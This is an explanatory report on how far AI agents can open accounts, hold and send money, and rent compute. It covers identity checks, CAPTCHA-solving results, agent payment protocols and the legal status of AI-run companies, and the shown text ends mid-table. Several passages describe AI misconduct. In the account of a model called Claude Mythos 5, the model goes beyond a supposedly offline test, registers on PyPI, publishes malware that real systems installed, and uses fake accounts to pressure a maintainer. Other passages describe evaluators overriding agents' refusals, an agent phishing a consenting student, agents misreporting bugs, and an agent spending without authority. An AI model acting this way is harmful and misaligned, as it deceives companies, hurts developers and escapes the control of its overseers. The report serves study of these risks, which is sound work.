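# How well AI agents can obtain money, accounts and computing power

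## What an AI agent needs in order to earn, hold and spend money

An AI agent is a language model that runs in a loop with tools such as a browser, email and a command line. The model reads a goal and writes its next action. A surrounding program carries out the action and adds the result to the text, which the model reads before choosing again. People already let such agents compare products, pay bills and run small shops. *How Agentic AI Will Reshape Payments* (Davidovic and Tourpe, 2026), a note for the International Monetary Fund (IMF), suggests that payments could shift from instructions people give to decisions agents make for them.

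Economic agency is the ability to earn, hold and spend money and to make commitments that others accept. Software starts without it, unlike an adult with a passport and a bank account. In *The Agent Economy*, Xu (2026) sets a high standard for independent economic agency, requiring an agent to own assets, enter binding agreements and bear its own costs. Xu argues that no current agent meets this standard, because a human always holds the legal identity, the bank account or the keys.

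An AI agent may make no money because it sells badly, or because no bank will open an account for it however well it sells. To separate these obstacles, it is useful to look at each step in earning, holding and spending money, and ask which steps current agents can already do, which they fail for lack of skill, and which are closed to them because the rules were made for people.

### From an account to a running machine

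The chain has six steps. The last concerns computing power (compute), which here mostly means rented servers with the chips that run AI models.

| Step | What goes in | What comes out |
|---|---|---|
| Get an account | A name, contact details, often proof of identity | Login details or keys that work |
| Receive money | An account, and somebody with a reason to pay | A balance |
| Keep it | A balance and the secrets that protect it | The same balance later, less fees and losses |
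| Pay | A balance, a recipient, authority to spend | A transfer that the recipient accepts |
| Buy something useful | A goal, a budget, a set of offers | Goods or services worth more than their price |
| Rent compute | A means of payment and access to a server company | A running machine with the agent's program on it |

A running machine lets the agent go on working, and so go on earning, which turns the chain into a loop.

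The law restricts agents most when they open an account. Banks and some other firms must by law establish who a customer is before and while serving them, a requirement known as know your customer (KYC). *Could financial infrastructure be used to govern AI agents?* (Denton, 2025), a post on the Bank of England's staff blog, groups KYC with the rules on money laundering and sanctions, which together require large banks, card networks and exchanges to watch for illegal flows of money and block them. According to Biometric Update's *Agentic AI pushes financial sector toward continuous identity*, KYC and multifactor authentication (such as a code sent to a phone) both rely on a human doing something explicit. The usual workaround is a human-provided account, which a person or firm opens and verifies before handing it to the agent, and most experiments start with one.

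Money then moves between parties over a payment rail, such as a card network, a bank transfer system or a blockchain (a ledger that many computers keep jointly). To spend it, the agent needs a wallet, the software that holds the necessary keys or credentials. *SoK* (Mao, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of security in commerce by agents, uses the word "wallet" for blockchain wallets, balances that a company keeps on a customer's behalf, and card credentials that a customer has delegated. The differences matter when the agent holds money, because a company can freeze a balance it keeps, whereas anyone who has the key to a blockchain wallet can empty it.

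Blockchain wallets also let agents avoid the identity check, since creating one takes only a pair of cryptographic keys, which any program can generate. Brian Armstrong, chief executive of the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase, argued in March 2026 that agents cannot open bank accounts because they cannot pass identity checks, but that they can have crypto wallets (FinTech Weekly, 2026). Coinbase had launched wallets for agents a month earlier, so Armstrong had a commercial interest in the argument, but his technical claim is correct.

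Such a wallet often holds a stablecoin, a digital token that its issuer designs to keep a fixed value, usually one US dollar. Carapella, Lubis and Vardoulakis (2026) report in *Stablecoins in 2025*, a Federal Reserve note, that the total market value of stablecoins grew by about 50 percent during 2025. The total has passed $300 billion, about 97 percent of it in tokens that track the dollar, according to IMF figures in crypto.news' *IMF warns dollar stablecoins risk eroding monetary sovereignty*. Fintech News, also drawing on IMF work, explained that a stablecoin can trade below its target value when the assets behind it lose value or are hard to sell.

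Sources disagree about how much an agent can do with a wallet but no identity. Denton argues that hiring and procurement still run mostly through the regulated system, and that anyone exchanging tokens for ordinary money faces checks. In *Self-Sovereign Agent*, Qu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) point to a growing number of model providers and server companies that accept cryptocurrency directly, so an agent might never need to convert anything. The answer depends largely on what the agent wants to buy. It can plausibly pay only in cryptocurrency for a long time if it needs just model calls and servers, but not if it wants a warehouse and a delivery van.

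Paying for something and choosing a good purchase are separate steps, because an agent can do one without the other. Denton recounts the case of a *Washington Post* journalist whose agent, OpenAI's Operator, spent $31 on a dozen eggs, including a $3 priority fee and a $3 tip, without asking for confirmation. The payment went through, but the agent judged the price badly and lacked the authority to spend the money. Payment companies are therefore working on mandates, which are signed records of what someone has authorised an agent to buy and within what limits.

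Finally there is the cost of the agent itself. Inference cost is what it costs to run a model while it works, and an agent incurs it with every action, including the useless ones. The agent (or whoever pays for it) can buy model calls from a provider, or rent a server and run an open-weight model, one whose files anyone can download. Qu and colleagues write down the condition for an agent to fund itself over some period, say a week:

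E[R] ≥ C(inference) + C(tools) + C(cloud) + C(transactions) + C(retries)

E[R] is the revenue the agent can expect over the period. The costs are, in order, running the model, paying for outside software services, renting servers and storage, transaction fees, and the waste from failed attempts. Qu and colleagues cite one model whose developer reports running costs of about a dollar an hour in some configurations. At that rate, an agent running around the clock would have to earn about $168 a week to cover this cost alone. Because failed attempts cost money, a gain in skill both raises revenue and lowers costs.

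Small failure rates compound across the six steps. An agent that completed each step 90 percent of the time would complete all six about 53 percent of the time, assuming that it could not retry and that failures were independent. Real agents can retry, so this figure is only an illustration. A human helper could also improve an agent's chances, because opening an account once removes that step from every later attempt.

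### Whose money it is, and who answers for it

A principal is the person or firm that an agent acts for and that is legally responsible for it. Economic agency comes in three kinds, depending on what the principal does.

**Spending a principal's money within limits.** In this arrangement the agent doesn't have to earn money, because it receives a budget and a task and pays from existing accounts. Several ordinary financial products work this way, letting agents use a consumer's bank account or an existing payment network, as *Giving AI Agents Access to Cryptocurrency and Smart Contracts Creates New Vectors* (2025) noted. The law here is still unsettled. Munday (2026), in *Agentic commerce and the battleground for new payments infrastructure* on the Bank of England's staff blog, states that whoever deploys an agent keeps legal responsibility for what it does. But according to the law firm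 Clifford Chance's *Roundtable on Agentic Payments and the Emerging Regulatory Landscape* (2026), no legally recognised framework exists for delegating payment authority to an AI agent unless the agent has legal personality. So it may be clear who pays for a mistake but unclear what the agent had permission to do. One response is "know your agent" checks, which identify the software, its principal and what it is allowed to do.

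**Running a business in human-provided accounts.** The agent now has to try to make a profit by setting prices, ordering stock and answering customers. People still open the accounts, own the business and usually pay for the model. Proposals to let AI systems run companies in their own right have not changed that. Argentina's government has proposed a bill for "non-human corporations", but it would still require a human legal representative and a human promoter with unlimited liability, according to *Argentina's AI-run companies plan still can't do without humans* (Stanciuc, 2026). It was still a bill in late September 2026, when *Milei y su plan de crear un "laboratorio de impunidad artificial"* (ABC Color, 2026) reported the objections of experts who called it a leap into the void. Delaware has a similar proposal, according to Hadfield, Hendrycks and Wu (2026), who doubt that legal personhood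 is needed to hold anyone accountable and worry that people could use it to avoid liability.

**An agent with no principal** would have to complete every step itself, from opening its first account to obtaining the server it runs on, and nobody would guarantee its promises. Munday holds that agents always require human deployment, which is hard to dispute as a claim about how agents start. Qu and colleagues argue that an agent that later earns enough to pay its own bills could keep running after its operator lost interest or disappeared. Someone might still be legally responsible for the agent but impossible to find. As of April 2026, Qu and colleagues knew of only partial examples, mostly chatbots with crypto wallets that depended on a single source of income.

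Placing these three on a single scale of autonomy would confuse how independently an agent carries out its work with who sets its goals and boundaries. Donnat draws this distinction in *Governing AI Economic Agency*. Mao and colleagues grade financial agents from Level 0, where the agent only advises, to Level 3, where people set goals and constraints but do not approve individual transactions. An agent at Level 3 can still belong to a bank that is responsible for every trade.

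Results for one kind of agent, whether successes or failures, do not carry over to another. Reliably buying groceries with a saved card does not show that an agent can find a customer or set a price. An agent that runs a shop at a profit has shown some business skill, but a person passed the identity checks, and the profit may leave out the cost of inference. Qu and colleagues complain of a shortage of tests that measure revenue and running costs together. An agent that cannot get past a sign-up form may still sell well once somebody gives it an account. An agent with no principal, or with a criminal one, might steal credentials or money, which a test of honest shopkeeping would not detect.

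In *Governing AI Economic Agency*, Donnat divides access to the human economy into six "gates": legal standing, finance, digital services, the physical world, scarce inputs such as compute and energy, and the labour market. Donnat argues that the danger of opening one gate depends on the others. Access to payments matters far more if the agent can also find paid work and rent compute at scale. Donnat puts legal standing first because it determines what counts as an owner or a contract. An agent with the keys to a wallet can move the tokens in it without legally owning them, and a supplier it cheats has nobody to sue unless a principal can be found.

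### The 2023 tests

Evaluators began asking whether AI agents could earn and spend money because they worried about losing control of AI systems, well before agents were buying much. ARC Evals, then the evaluations team of the Alignment Research Center and now the independent evaluator METR, wanted to know whether a model could sustain itself. *Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks* (Kinniment, Sato and colleagues, 2023) called this ability "autonomous replication and adaptation". A system has it to the extent that it can make money (for example, through freelance work or cybercrime), use money or other resources to get more compute, install its own files on new machines and improve itself, and change course when a plan fails. The definition excluded the ability to escape a developer's control, since somebody might leak or steal the model's files anyway. The concern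 was that once a system can pay for its own copies, it becomes very hard to estimate how much harm it could do.

The team built four simple agents from versions of OpenAI's GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude and gave each one 12 tasks, for 48 runs. The easy tasks included finding a password in a file system and listing the day's most-read BBC articles. Tasks of medium difficulty included setting up a Bitcoin wallet, placing a phone call through an online service, and installing a small language model on a rented Amazon server. The hardest included retraining a model to handle longer texts and tricking a real student, who had consented, into giving up a university password. Human overseers intercepted any email to the student. Because the test measured ability rather than willingness, they also overrode the agents' refusals, typically by replacing a sentence such as "I cannot complete this task"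 with a promise to make a plan.

The agents completed only the easiest tasks. Kinniment and colleagues had chosen tasks that they thought easier than surviving unaided in the real world, so the failures meant that these agents were far from being able to do that. Success would have been weaker evidence that they could, because no task required an agent to earn anything, and the team supplied the accounts for most tasks because the agents so often failed to create their own. The released version of GPT-4 completed three more tasks than an earlier version with less fine-tuning (further training that adjusts a finished model), and the team warned that the next generation might do much better. Agents have since improved at several of the same skills in British government tests, though only in controlled, simplified environments, according to AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*.

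In the password task, a GPT-4 agent met several different obstacles in a single run. It researched the wrong person, who had the same name as the student, and then produced an unconvincing fake login page. To host the page, it tried to open an account with a web hosting company, but it entered an invented email address even though it had a working one. A security check stopped it at the first company, and at the second it repeatedly clicked the wrong part of the page until the run ended. A better model would use the right address and find the right button, but the security check is a different sort of problem because companies put such checks on sign-up forms to keep automated visitors out.

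## Opening an account: sign-up barriers and identity checks

Suppose an AI agent sells T-shirts online and needs an account with a company that will take customers' payments. The company first runs automatic checks to keep out bots. Because it handles money, it also has to find out which person or firm it is dealing with. A more skilful agent will get further with the automatic checks, but skill doesn't give it the legal identity it needs for the identity check.

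### Barriers before any identity check

Sign-up forms often contain a CAPTCHA, a puzzle that most people can solve but that is designed to stop most software. Early versions had users copy out blurred, squiggly letters. Later ones have them pick out similar pictures, do a simple sum or line up objects, according to Communications of the ACM's *Verification Systems Face an Identity Crisis*. Websites use CAPTCHAs to stop bots from opening free email accounts, posting fake comments and spreading spam.

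The company then usually sends a code or a link to an email address or phone number to confirm that the visitor can read messages there. It may also reject some kinds of address. PyPI, the public index from which programmers install most Python software, checks the reputation of each email address at registration and rejects those it identifies as disposable. A more reputable email provider may require a phone number, which generally costs money. An agent that starts with nothing may therefore need one account before it can open another.

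The company can also see the visitor's IP address, which shows roughly where a connection comes from. Agents mostly run on rented servers, so their traffic comes from data centres, unlike that of most human customers. Some sites block connections from these addresses before the visitor has typed anything.

An agent that passes these checks still has a new account, which companies trust less than an established one. Discussion sites may hide or delete a newcomer's posts. Payment companies and freelance marketplaces often hold a new seller's earnings for some days, which gives buyers time to complain and the company time to notice fraud. Waiting requires no skill, but an agent that pays for its own server and model calls has to cover those costs until the earnings are released.

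### How well agents solve CAPTCHAs

Researchers have tested CAPTCHAs more systematically than any other barrier. Yaxin Luo and Zhaoyi Li, doctoral students at MBZUAI, an AI university in Abu Dhabi, began studying them because a shopping agent they were building kept getting stuck at login or checkout. They found that major tests of web agents had deliberately left out pages with CAPTCHAs, which makes agents look better prepared for the real web than they are.

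MBZUAI's *CAPTCHAs aren’t just annoying, they’re a reality check for AI agents* (2025) describes Open CaptchaWorld, a test with 20 types of puzzle. Agents see the puzzles as screenshots and answer by clicking, dragging and typing. People solved 93.3 percent of the puzzles and the best agent solved about 40 percent. The agents often understood what to do but clicked a few dozen pixels off target or could not control a slider finely enough. The best agent was also the most expensive, at about $66 for one run of the test.

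Newer models do much better on simple pages. In June 2026, *HLL* (Song, Su and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models on ten types of puzzle in a simulated browser. It then made the task more realistic by surrounding the puzzle with distracting content, making the puzzles harder, or accepting a correct answer only if the agent's recorded clicks and drags fitted a genuine attempt to solve it. The table gives the percentage of puzzles that the five strongest models solved.

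| Model | Clean page | Cluttered page | Harder puzzles | Solving process also checked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 90 | 79 | 62 | 24 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 74 | 66 | 24 | 45 |
| GPT-5.4 | 70 | 70 | 37 | 26 |
| Grok 4 | 58 | 49 | 9 | 11 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 35 | 26 | 6 | 5 |

The columns are not strictly comparable, because only five of the ten puzzle types had harder versions and only eight allowed a check on the solving process. But the drop in the last column remains when only those eight types are compared. Claude Opus 4.6 solved 88 percent of them when only the answer counted and 24 percent when the process counted too. Copying out distorted text, the oldest kind of CAPTCHA, no longer keeps out a leading model, since all five models solved at least 97 percent of those puzzles. Clicking a series of icons in the right order was much harder, with a best score of about 56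 percent.

The two tests used different puzzles, so they don't show that success rose from 40 to 90 percent in a year. Song and colleagues also did not reproduce everything that a commercial bot detector does, so the scores may overstate the agents' ability. But companies have released stronger models since, and an agent may get several tries. At 45 percent per try, three independent tries would give it about an 83 percent chance of passing at least once (1 − 0.55³). A website can count failures and block the visitor, which is one reason to combine a puzzle with other checks.

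### What happened at real sign-up forms

In a public experiment called the AI Village, agents have to deal with email confirmation, network addresses and suspicious moderators, which laboratory puzzles leave out. AI Digest, the charity that runs it, gives a group of agents their own computers and a shared chat, and usually sets them a new goal each week.

In September 2025, AI agents tried to run an experiment on human subjects, for which they needed 126 responses. When they tried to recruit people online, Discord showed them CAPTCHAs they could not solve, Reddit's network security blocked them, LinkedIn's Google sign-in looped, and a confirmation email from Hacker News never arrived. Twitter suspended some of their accounts. They collected 39 responses, according to AI Digest's *Design, run and write up a human subjects experiment*. The free version of their survey tool stopped at ten responses,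 so they needed a member of staff to upgrade it for $59 a month.

These records may be unreliable. A language model wrote the summaries, which carry a warning about inaccuracies, and the agents were poor judges of what had gone wrong. In a debate exercise the week before, they found that 48 percent of the bugs they had reported could not be reproduced, according to AI Digest's timeline. An email they reported as missing may therefore have arrived. Still, agents repeatedly had trouble with outside sites. An earlier agent was banned from Reddit, and a Reddit campaign against poverty failed at the same obstacle in October 2025. The organisers concluded in AI Digest's *Season 1 Recap* that the internet is "at least somewhat hostile to agents".

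Better models still face this hostility. *More capable AI, less money raised* (Tekofsky, 2026) describes how Gemini 3.1 tried to post on Hacker News and the forum LessWrong during a charity drive and learned that its writing did not look human. This problem involved no puzzle, so a model that solves every CAPTCHA could still have it.

An email that Schneier published in September 2026, in *AI Agents Are Now Emailing Me with Their Security Concerns*, gives a more detailed list of obstacles, though it is only an anecdote. The sender claimed to be an autonomous agent called Tenner. Its operator had supposedly given it a rented server, a budget for model calls, a crypto wallet containing $4.75 and 24 hours to turn that money into $10. The operator had also supposedly told it not to use the operator's identity, defeat identity verification or deny being an AI to anyone who sincerely asked.

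Tenner reported that it never reached an identity check in twenty hours. CAPTCHAs stopped it at several sites. GitHub refused its data-centre address, Hacker News let it register but hid its posts, and another forum deleted a post because the account was less than seven days old. Payment companies and freelance marketplaces would have paid out only after about two days. A marketplace built for AI agents accepted it without asking for its identity, but the only suitable task required a stake of $13.27, more than it had.

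Nobody has established how much of this an agent did alone. When a commenter suggested that a person might be posing as an AI, Schneier answered "Possibly", adding that the emails read like AI writing. The result also depends partly on the deadline, since an agent with 24 hours can't wait out a two-day payout delay, while one with a month can. Tenner never reached an identity check, but payment companies commonly verify sellers before paying out, so it would probably have faced one if it had had more time.

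Tenner's other complaint, that websites treat a bot that declares itself exactly like one that hides, is too sweeping. Claude Sonnet 4.6, one of the AI Village's agents, introduced itself as an AI when it posted an appeal for Doctors Without Borders on the Effective Altruism Forum. But few sites offer a way for declared bots to take part, and some set traps for them. A second email that Schneier published reported a survey of Lemmy, a network of discussion sites. Of 257 sites that make newcomers fill in an application, eight had included an instruction aimed at language models, so that an agent would reveal itself by obeying.

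Agents that ignore the rules have got further. In July 2026, Anthropic disclosed in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* that the model Claude Mythos 5 had opened a real account during a security test. The test's instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open. The model set out to publish software on PyPI. According to Willison (2026), who quotes the company, it needed an email address to register, a phone number to get the email address, and money to get the phone number. It tried several ways of obtaining money, but all failed.

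Capelouto (2026), in *AI agents hate CAPTCHA, too*, reported that PyPI's CAPTCHA also stumped the model. But according to Anthropic's later analysis, the model eventually registered without paying and published malicious software that 15 real systems installed. Automated scanners got the package removed about an hour after it appeared.

This run shows that a series of barriers may delay a persistent agent without stopping it, though a single run cannot show how often that would happen. *Claude Mythos 5 made fake accounts to push malware on real developers* (Constantin, 2026) reported findings from Anthropic and Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) that, in another case, the same model had used fake accounts to pressure a volunteer who maintains software on GitHub. Neither case involved a bank, and free software sites generally let people register under any name, so these incidents are no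 evidence that the model could have opened an account that requires a verified identity.

### The identity check

Our T-shirt agent has now confirmed an email address and solved the puzzle. Next it meets the KYC check.

Under the US Customer Identification Program rule, a bank must obtain a person's name, date of birth, address and identification number (for Americans, a taxpayer number) before opening an account for them. An agent can give a name but has no true answer to the rest. In MMM-Bench, a test of selling to real customers, agents invented birth dates. The bank must then verify enough of the information to form a reasonable belief that it knows who the customer is. It can examine a passport or driving licence, or check the details against a credit bureau's records or a public database. A company opening an account must also identify anyone who owns 25 percent or more of it and one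 person with significant responsibility for running it.

The European Union's current rules come from a 2015 directive, which member states have written into national law. Firms must identify the customer, verify that identity using a reliable, independent source, and learn what the account is for. If the customer is a company, they must also find out who ultimately owns or controls it. A regulation due to apply from July 2027 makes the rules more uniform and specifies what firms must collect from an individual, including place and date of birth, nationality and usual address.

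Many firms check identity through a phone or laptop camera. The customer photographs an identity document, and software reads the printed details, checks that they are consistent and looks for signs of tampering. Some documents also contain a chip whose data the software can compare with the printed page. The customer then takes a selfie or a short video. Software compares the face with the photograph on the document and estimates whether a live person is in front of the camera (liveness detection). The firm also compares the name with sanctions lists, and staff usually review doubtful cases.

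Approval does not end the scrutiny. Some banks discovered false documents only later, when something else about an account made them look again, as ABA Banking Journal (2024) reported from guidance by FinCEN, the US Treasury's financial crimes unit. The warning signs included:

- logins from a network address that does not fit the customer's profile
- many similar accounts that seem to act together
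- large numbers of rejected or reversed payments
- rapid transactions in an account with little history

An agent doing legitimate work could set off several of these alarms. It works quickly, often from a data centre, and a firm may run dozens of copies that behave almost identically. So a bank that tightened its fraud monitoring might also freeze accounts where agents were doing what their owners wanted.

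Little is known about how current agents fare at a bank's identity check. The AI Village summaries, Tenner's email and the Anthropic incident all concern obstacles that come before it.

### Who can be the customer

Even an agent that could complete every form could not itself be a customer, because a customer has to be a person in law. US money-laundering rules define a "person" to include individuals, companies, partnerships, trusts and other bodies that the law recognises. An AI system has no legal personality, so it cannot own property, make a contract in its own name or answer a lawsuit.

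Under existing rules, when an individual opens an account for a group that is not a legal person, such as a civic club, the bank treats that individual as its customer. An account for an AI agent would most naturally work the same way, with a person or company as the customer and the agent as a user at most.

*Who is the 'I' in AI?* (Ramil, Al Kafi and colleagues, 2026) also points out that a passport identifies someone because each person has one body, whereas anyone can make thousands of identical copies of an agent. If each copy could be a customer, one operator could pose as many customers. The paper's proposed solution still ties each agent's actions to a responsible human, as do most know-your-agent schemes.

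An agent might get around this by running a company, since a company is a legal person. The law professor Shawn Bayern argued in *Of Bitcoins, Independently Wealthy Software, and the Zero-Member LLC* (2014) that American law might already allow it. A founder would set up a limited liability company, write an agreement binding it to follow a program's decisions, and then leave, so that the company had no members. Lynn LoPucki, another law professor, warned against such companies in *Algorithmic Entities* (2018), arguing that they would suit criminals because there would be no human to punish.

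In 2017 the European Parliament asked the European Commission to consider eventually giving the most sophisticated robots the status of "electronic persons", which would make the robots responsible for damage they caused. More than 150 experts objected in an open letter the following year, partly because they thought company law was a poor model, since it assumes that people represent and direct a company. Argentina's proposal for AI-run companies is consistent with that objection, because it still requires people behind each one. Hadfield and colleagues' worry about people avoiding liability applies even more to a company with no people behind it.

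Even if company law allowed an AI to run a company with no members, banking rules could still prevent the company from lawfully opening an ordinary account without a human officer. Such a company would have no owners to report, but the American rule also requires the name of one individual who runs it, and a program does not qualify. European rules similarly require identifying senior managers when no ultimate owner can be found.

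### AI-made documents and faces

An identity check is only as reliable as the evidence customers present, and generative AI has made false evidence cheaper to produce. In November 2024, FinCEN alerted banks to fraud schemes that use deepfakes, which are realistic images, video or audio made with AI (FinCEN, 2024). *FinCEN Warns of Criminal Use of Deepfake Technology to Circumvent Controls* (2024), a summary by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, says that criminals were creating identity documents, photographs and videos to open fraudulent accounts or get into other people's, and that this kind of fraud was rising.

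Europol, the EU's police agency, also warned in its 2025 assessment of organised crime that criminals use synthetic media to impersonate people. In December 2025 the Financial Action Task Force (FATF), which sets international standards against money laundering, published a survey of threats from AI and deepfakes. Patomak's *Combatting AI-Enabled Fraud* explains that one remedy in the survey is to confirm a customer's identity with information from independent sources. This helps against forged documents, because a convincing picture of a licence does not create a matching entry in a government database. It helps less when a criminal has stolen a real person's details, because the database already contains them.

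The official figures are much less specific than the warnings. FinCEN linked about 1.6 million of the reports that financial firms filed in 2021, or 42 percent, to the misuse of identity. Those reports involved $212 billion in suspicious activity. They cover stolen and false identities of every kind, mostly from before image generators worked well, and they record suspicions rather than proven losses.

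False applicants also target public benefits. In July, FinCEN (2026) issued an alert on fraud against federal student aid. It cited an Education Department announcement that the department had prevented more than $1 billion of such fraud in 2025. That total covers student-aid fraud in general, so it does not measure how much AI contributed.

In the cases behind these warnings, people use AI to make a document or a face and then run the fraud themselves, rather than having an agent open an account on its own. Agents may come to do more of this process themselves. If they could produce evidence that firms accepted, passing an identity check would no longer require a human and would depend on the agent's skill, as passing a CAPTCHA does. Monitoring accounts after approval and checking applications against records that applicants cannot create would then matter more.

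### What human-provided accounts hide

In most experiments with real money, people deal with all these problems in advance. According to Binksmith's *How the AI Village works*, staff set up each new agent with a Google account, including email, and a GitHub account. Many other websites let visitors sign in with Google, and some agents have joined Substack, Twitter and Printful, which prints and ships merchandise, this way. Until August 2025, members of the public could also message the agents, and often helped them when they were stuck.

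In other cases, too, people gave the agents accounts, money or other resources. Kinniment and colleagues supplied the accounts for most of their 2023 tasks, and the agent that bought the expensive eggs was spending a journalist's money. Even Tenner, if the story is true, began with a server, a wallet and a model budget from its operator.

An agent acting alone would have to get the account as well, so its chance of success is roughly

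P(succeeds alone) = P(gets the account) × P(succeeds once it has the account)

The experiments estimate only the last term, the chance that an agent turns a profit once it has an account. If, hypothetically, an agent turned a profit in 60 percent of trials but could open the necessary account only 5 percent of the time, it would succeed without human help in about 3 percent of attempts. But it could try more than once, and it would need to open each account only once to make many sales or share the login with copies of itself. A low success rate at sign-up is therefore less reassuring if the agent has plenty of time than if it has a day.

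The records of failure are also limited because the agents in them mostly followed rules. AI Village agents need approval before they contact strangers, and Tenner was told not to get around identity checks. Their failures are good evidence about honest agents, which is what a business owner wants to know about. The unplanned Anthropic incident is more informative about agents that lie or steal.

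Evaluators could directly test whether an agent can open accounts by starting it with none and recording where it stops. They have reason not to do this on the open internet, because the agent might deceive real companies, and giving a bank false details can be a crime. A bank or payment company could run the test on a copy of its own sign-up system, with invented customers and no real money, and publish the results.

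## How an agent holds and sends money

Once a person has passed the identity check and handed over an account, the agent needs a way to pay from it. The main difference between paying by card and paying over a blockchain is how easily a mistaken payment can be reversed. Banks handle card payments and can often take the money back from the seller. A stablecoin payment over a blockchain goes through within seconds, and normally only the recipient can return it.

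### Buying with a card under a mandate

The Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), which Google launched in 2025, is a set of rules for proving that a person permitted an agent's purchase. According to *Agents of Commerce*, it covers cards, bank transfers and cryptocurrency. In an example from *Agent Payments Protocol (AP2)*, a guide by the payment company Worldline, a person tells an agent to buy a pair of limited-edition sneakers that go on sale the following Tuesday, from one particular shop and for less than €250.

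The proof consists of digital signatures, codes that only the holder of a secret key can produce but that anyone can check. Eco's *AP2 Agent Payments Protocol explained* sets out the steps in version 0.2. If the buyer is away when the sneakers go on sale, the purchase runs roughly as follows:

1. The buyer signs two mandates in advance. The checkout mandate limits what the agent may buy and from whom, and the payment mandate covers the payment.
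2. When the sneakers go on sale, the shop prepares a checkout with the final price and signs it.
3. The agent sends the payment mandate to the company that holds the buyer's card details, and to the card network where one is involved. They check it and return a credential for the payment.
4. The agent gives the shop this credential and the checkout mandate. The shop confirms that the mandate matches the checkout it prepared, then charges the card through its usual payment processor.
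5. A receipt for the checkout and another for the payment complete the record.

A buyer who is present approves the finished checkout instead. Worldline describes an earlier version with three mandates, but the idea is the same. UCP's *AP2 Mandates*, part of the specification for a related shopping protocol, explains that two documents are used because the checkout mandate protects the business, which can show what the buyer agreed to, while the payment mandate protects the buyer's funds.

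The Agentic Commerce Protocol, from OpenAI and the payment company Stripe, standardises the messages that an AI assistant and a shop exchange at checkout, so that someone can buy a product without leaving the conversation. An ordinary payment processor still handles the charge and any refund (Mohammadkhani, Khekade and Kakkad, 2026, *Agentic Settlement Protocol*).

The card networks have added their own schemes. Visa Intelligent Commerce and Mastercard's Agent Pay give the agent a token, a substitute for the card number that the network can restrict or cancel without replacing the card. Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol helps shops tell approved agents from the bots they try to block.

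In all these arrangements the buyer gives permission, but the bank that issued the card still decides whether to approve each charge. Each charge is therefore subject to the mandate, any restrictions on the token, the card's own limit and the bank's fraud checks. The signature check would reject a forged mandate, but a genuine one might still be misused. Mohammadkhani and colleagues cite research in which attackers could replay mandates, or use them outside the situation they were signed for, in some implementations of AP2.

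A card payment is also reversible. It usually begins with an authorisation, which reserves the money, and the shop collects it later. The shop can cancel or refund the payment. If it refuses, the cardholder can ask the bank for a chargeback, which takes the money back from the shop.

It is less clear who bears the final loss. AP2 describes how the mandates can serve as evidence in a dispute, but that evidence doesn't settle who should pay when the buyer's permission was vague. US law limits a cardholder's liability for unauthorised credit-card charges to $50. This limit clearly applies when a thief makes the purchase, but it may not apply when the cardholder's own agent misreads the request and buys the wrong shoes for €240.

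Visa concedes in *Agentic payments from the ground up*, a summary of research with the data company Artemis, that the responsible party could be the user, the platform running the agent, the model's developer or the merchant. It adds that chargeback rules assume a single identifiable order placed at human speed. When an agent pays other agents, which then pay others, there may be no such order to dispute.

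These protocols are also new. Mao and colleagues judged in early 2026 that AP2 was still a research proposal without a widely adopted implementation. Its developers now plan to continue work on the standard in working groups at FIDO, an industry alliance for secure sign-in.

### Paying a web service in stablecoins

Now suppose that the agent needs a weather forecast that costs one cent. A card is a poor fit, because a fixed fee of, say, 30 cents would be thirty times the price. The engineers who built the web foresaw such purchases, and in 1997 they set aside a status code, 402, for "Payment Required". Hardly anyone used it. In 2025 Coinbase and the internet company Cloudflare built a payment protocol around it called x402, which the Linux Foundation now looks after. A purchase takes five steps:

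1. The agent asks a web service for the forecast.
2. The service replies with code 402, its price and the address to pay.
3. The agent signs an authorisation for that amount and repeats the request.
4. A company called a facilitator checks the authorisation and submits it to a blockchain, paying the network fee itself.
5. The stablecoin's program on the blockchain checks the signature and moves the money. The service sends the forecast.

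On Avalanche, one of the blockchains that support x402, the transfer becomes final in about a second. In the basic version of x402, "exact", the agent pays the advertised price. Another version, "upto", lets the agent authorise a maximum and pay for what it uses. A third lets it deposit money once and then sign a voucher for each request.

The agent authorises the payment itself, because its wallet holds the signing key. *Who's Actually Paying?* (Hodge, 2026), an analysis for the blockchain investigation company TRM Labs, points out that no human reviews the payment between the agent's signature and the transfer. A person can set limits beforehand, but they only work if the wallet enforces them. *Secure Autonomous Agent Payments* (Acharya, 2025) proposes a wallet that would reject any payment that lacks a matching mandate or exceeds a limit, such as $10 a day for cloud services. Acharya analysed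 the design's security on paper but did not test it with agents. Even if the wallet worked perfectly, the agent could still spend up to the limit on the wrong cloud services.

Nobody can reverse an exact payment once it is final. A refund is a new payment that the seller has to choose to make. The Machine Payments Protocol (MPP), a rival system from Stripe and the blockchain company Tempo, works the same way for ordinary charges. MPP's *Refunds* explains that the seller sends the money back to the customer's address. A stablecoin's issuer may be able to freeze a thief's tokens, but that does not by itself repay the victim.

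The facilitator is another risk. *When HTTP 402 Meets the Blockchain* (2026) warns that a flawed or compromised facilitator could misdirect payments or give access to someone who had not paid, even though the agent's signature covers the amount and the recipient and should prevent the facilitator from changing either. One facilitator may serve many websites, so a single fault could affect them all.

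Irreversible payment matters little for a one-cent forecast but much more for a flight, which the buyer may cancel or the airline may fail to provide. Coinbase and Shopify addressed this in 2025 with an escrow system, in which a blockchain program holds the buyer's money until the seller delivers. If the seller does not collect the money by a deadline, the buyer can take it back.

Mohammadkhani and colleagues, who work for a blockchain company, noticed a problem with the timing. An airline has its own deadline for issuing a ticket. If it issues the ticket just as the escrow expires, the buyer could end up with both the ticket and the money. Their proposed protocol therefore leaves a safety margin:

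M = T(submit) + T(include) + T(final) + δ

The terms of M are the time needed to submit the transaction that pays the seller, the time until the blockchain includes it, the time until it becomes final, and the possible error in the blockchain's clock. The airline has to issue the ticket at least M before the buyer can reclaim the money. If M were five minutes and the escrow expired at noon, the airline would have until 11:55.

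Escrow requires some trust in a middleman, which stablecoins were supposed to remove. In Mohammadkhani and colleagues' system, the operating company decides when to release the money. If it does so before the ticket is issued, the buyer has to seek a refund. Mohammadkhani and colleagues have not yet published measurements from a working version.

The table compares the likely outcome when something goes wrong. It assumes an exact x402 payment without escrow.

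| What goes wrong | Card payment under a mandate | x402 payment |
|---|---|---|
| The agent tries to exceed its limit | The card provider or shop should refuse | The payment goes through unless the wallet enforces the limit |
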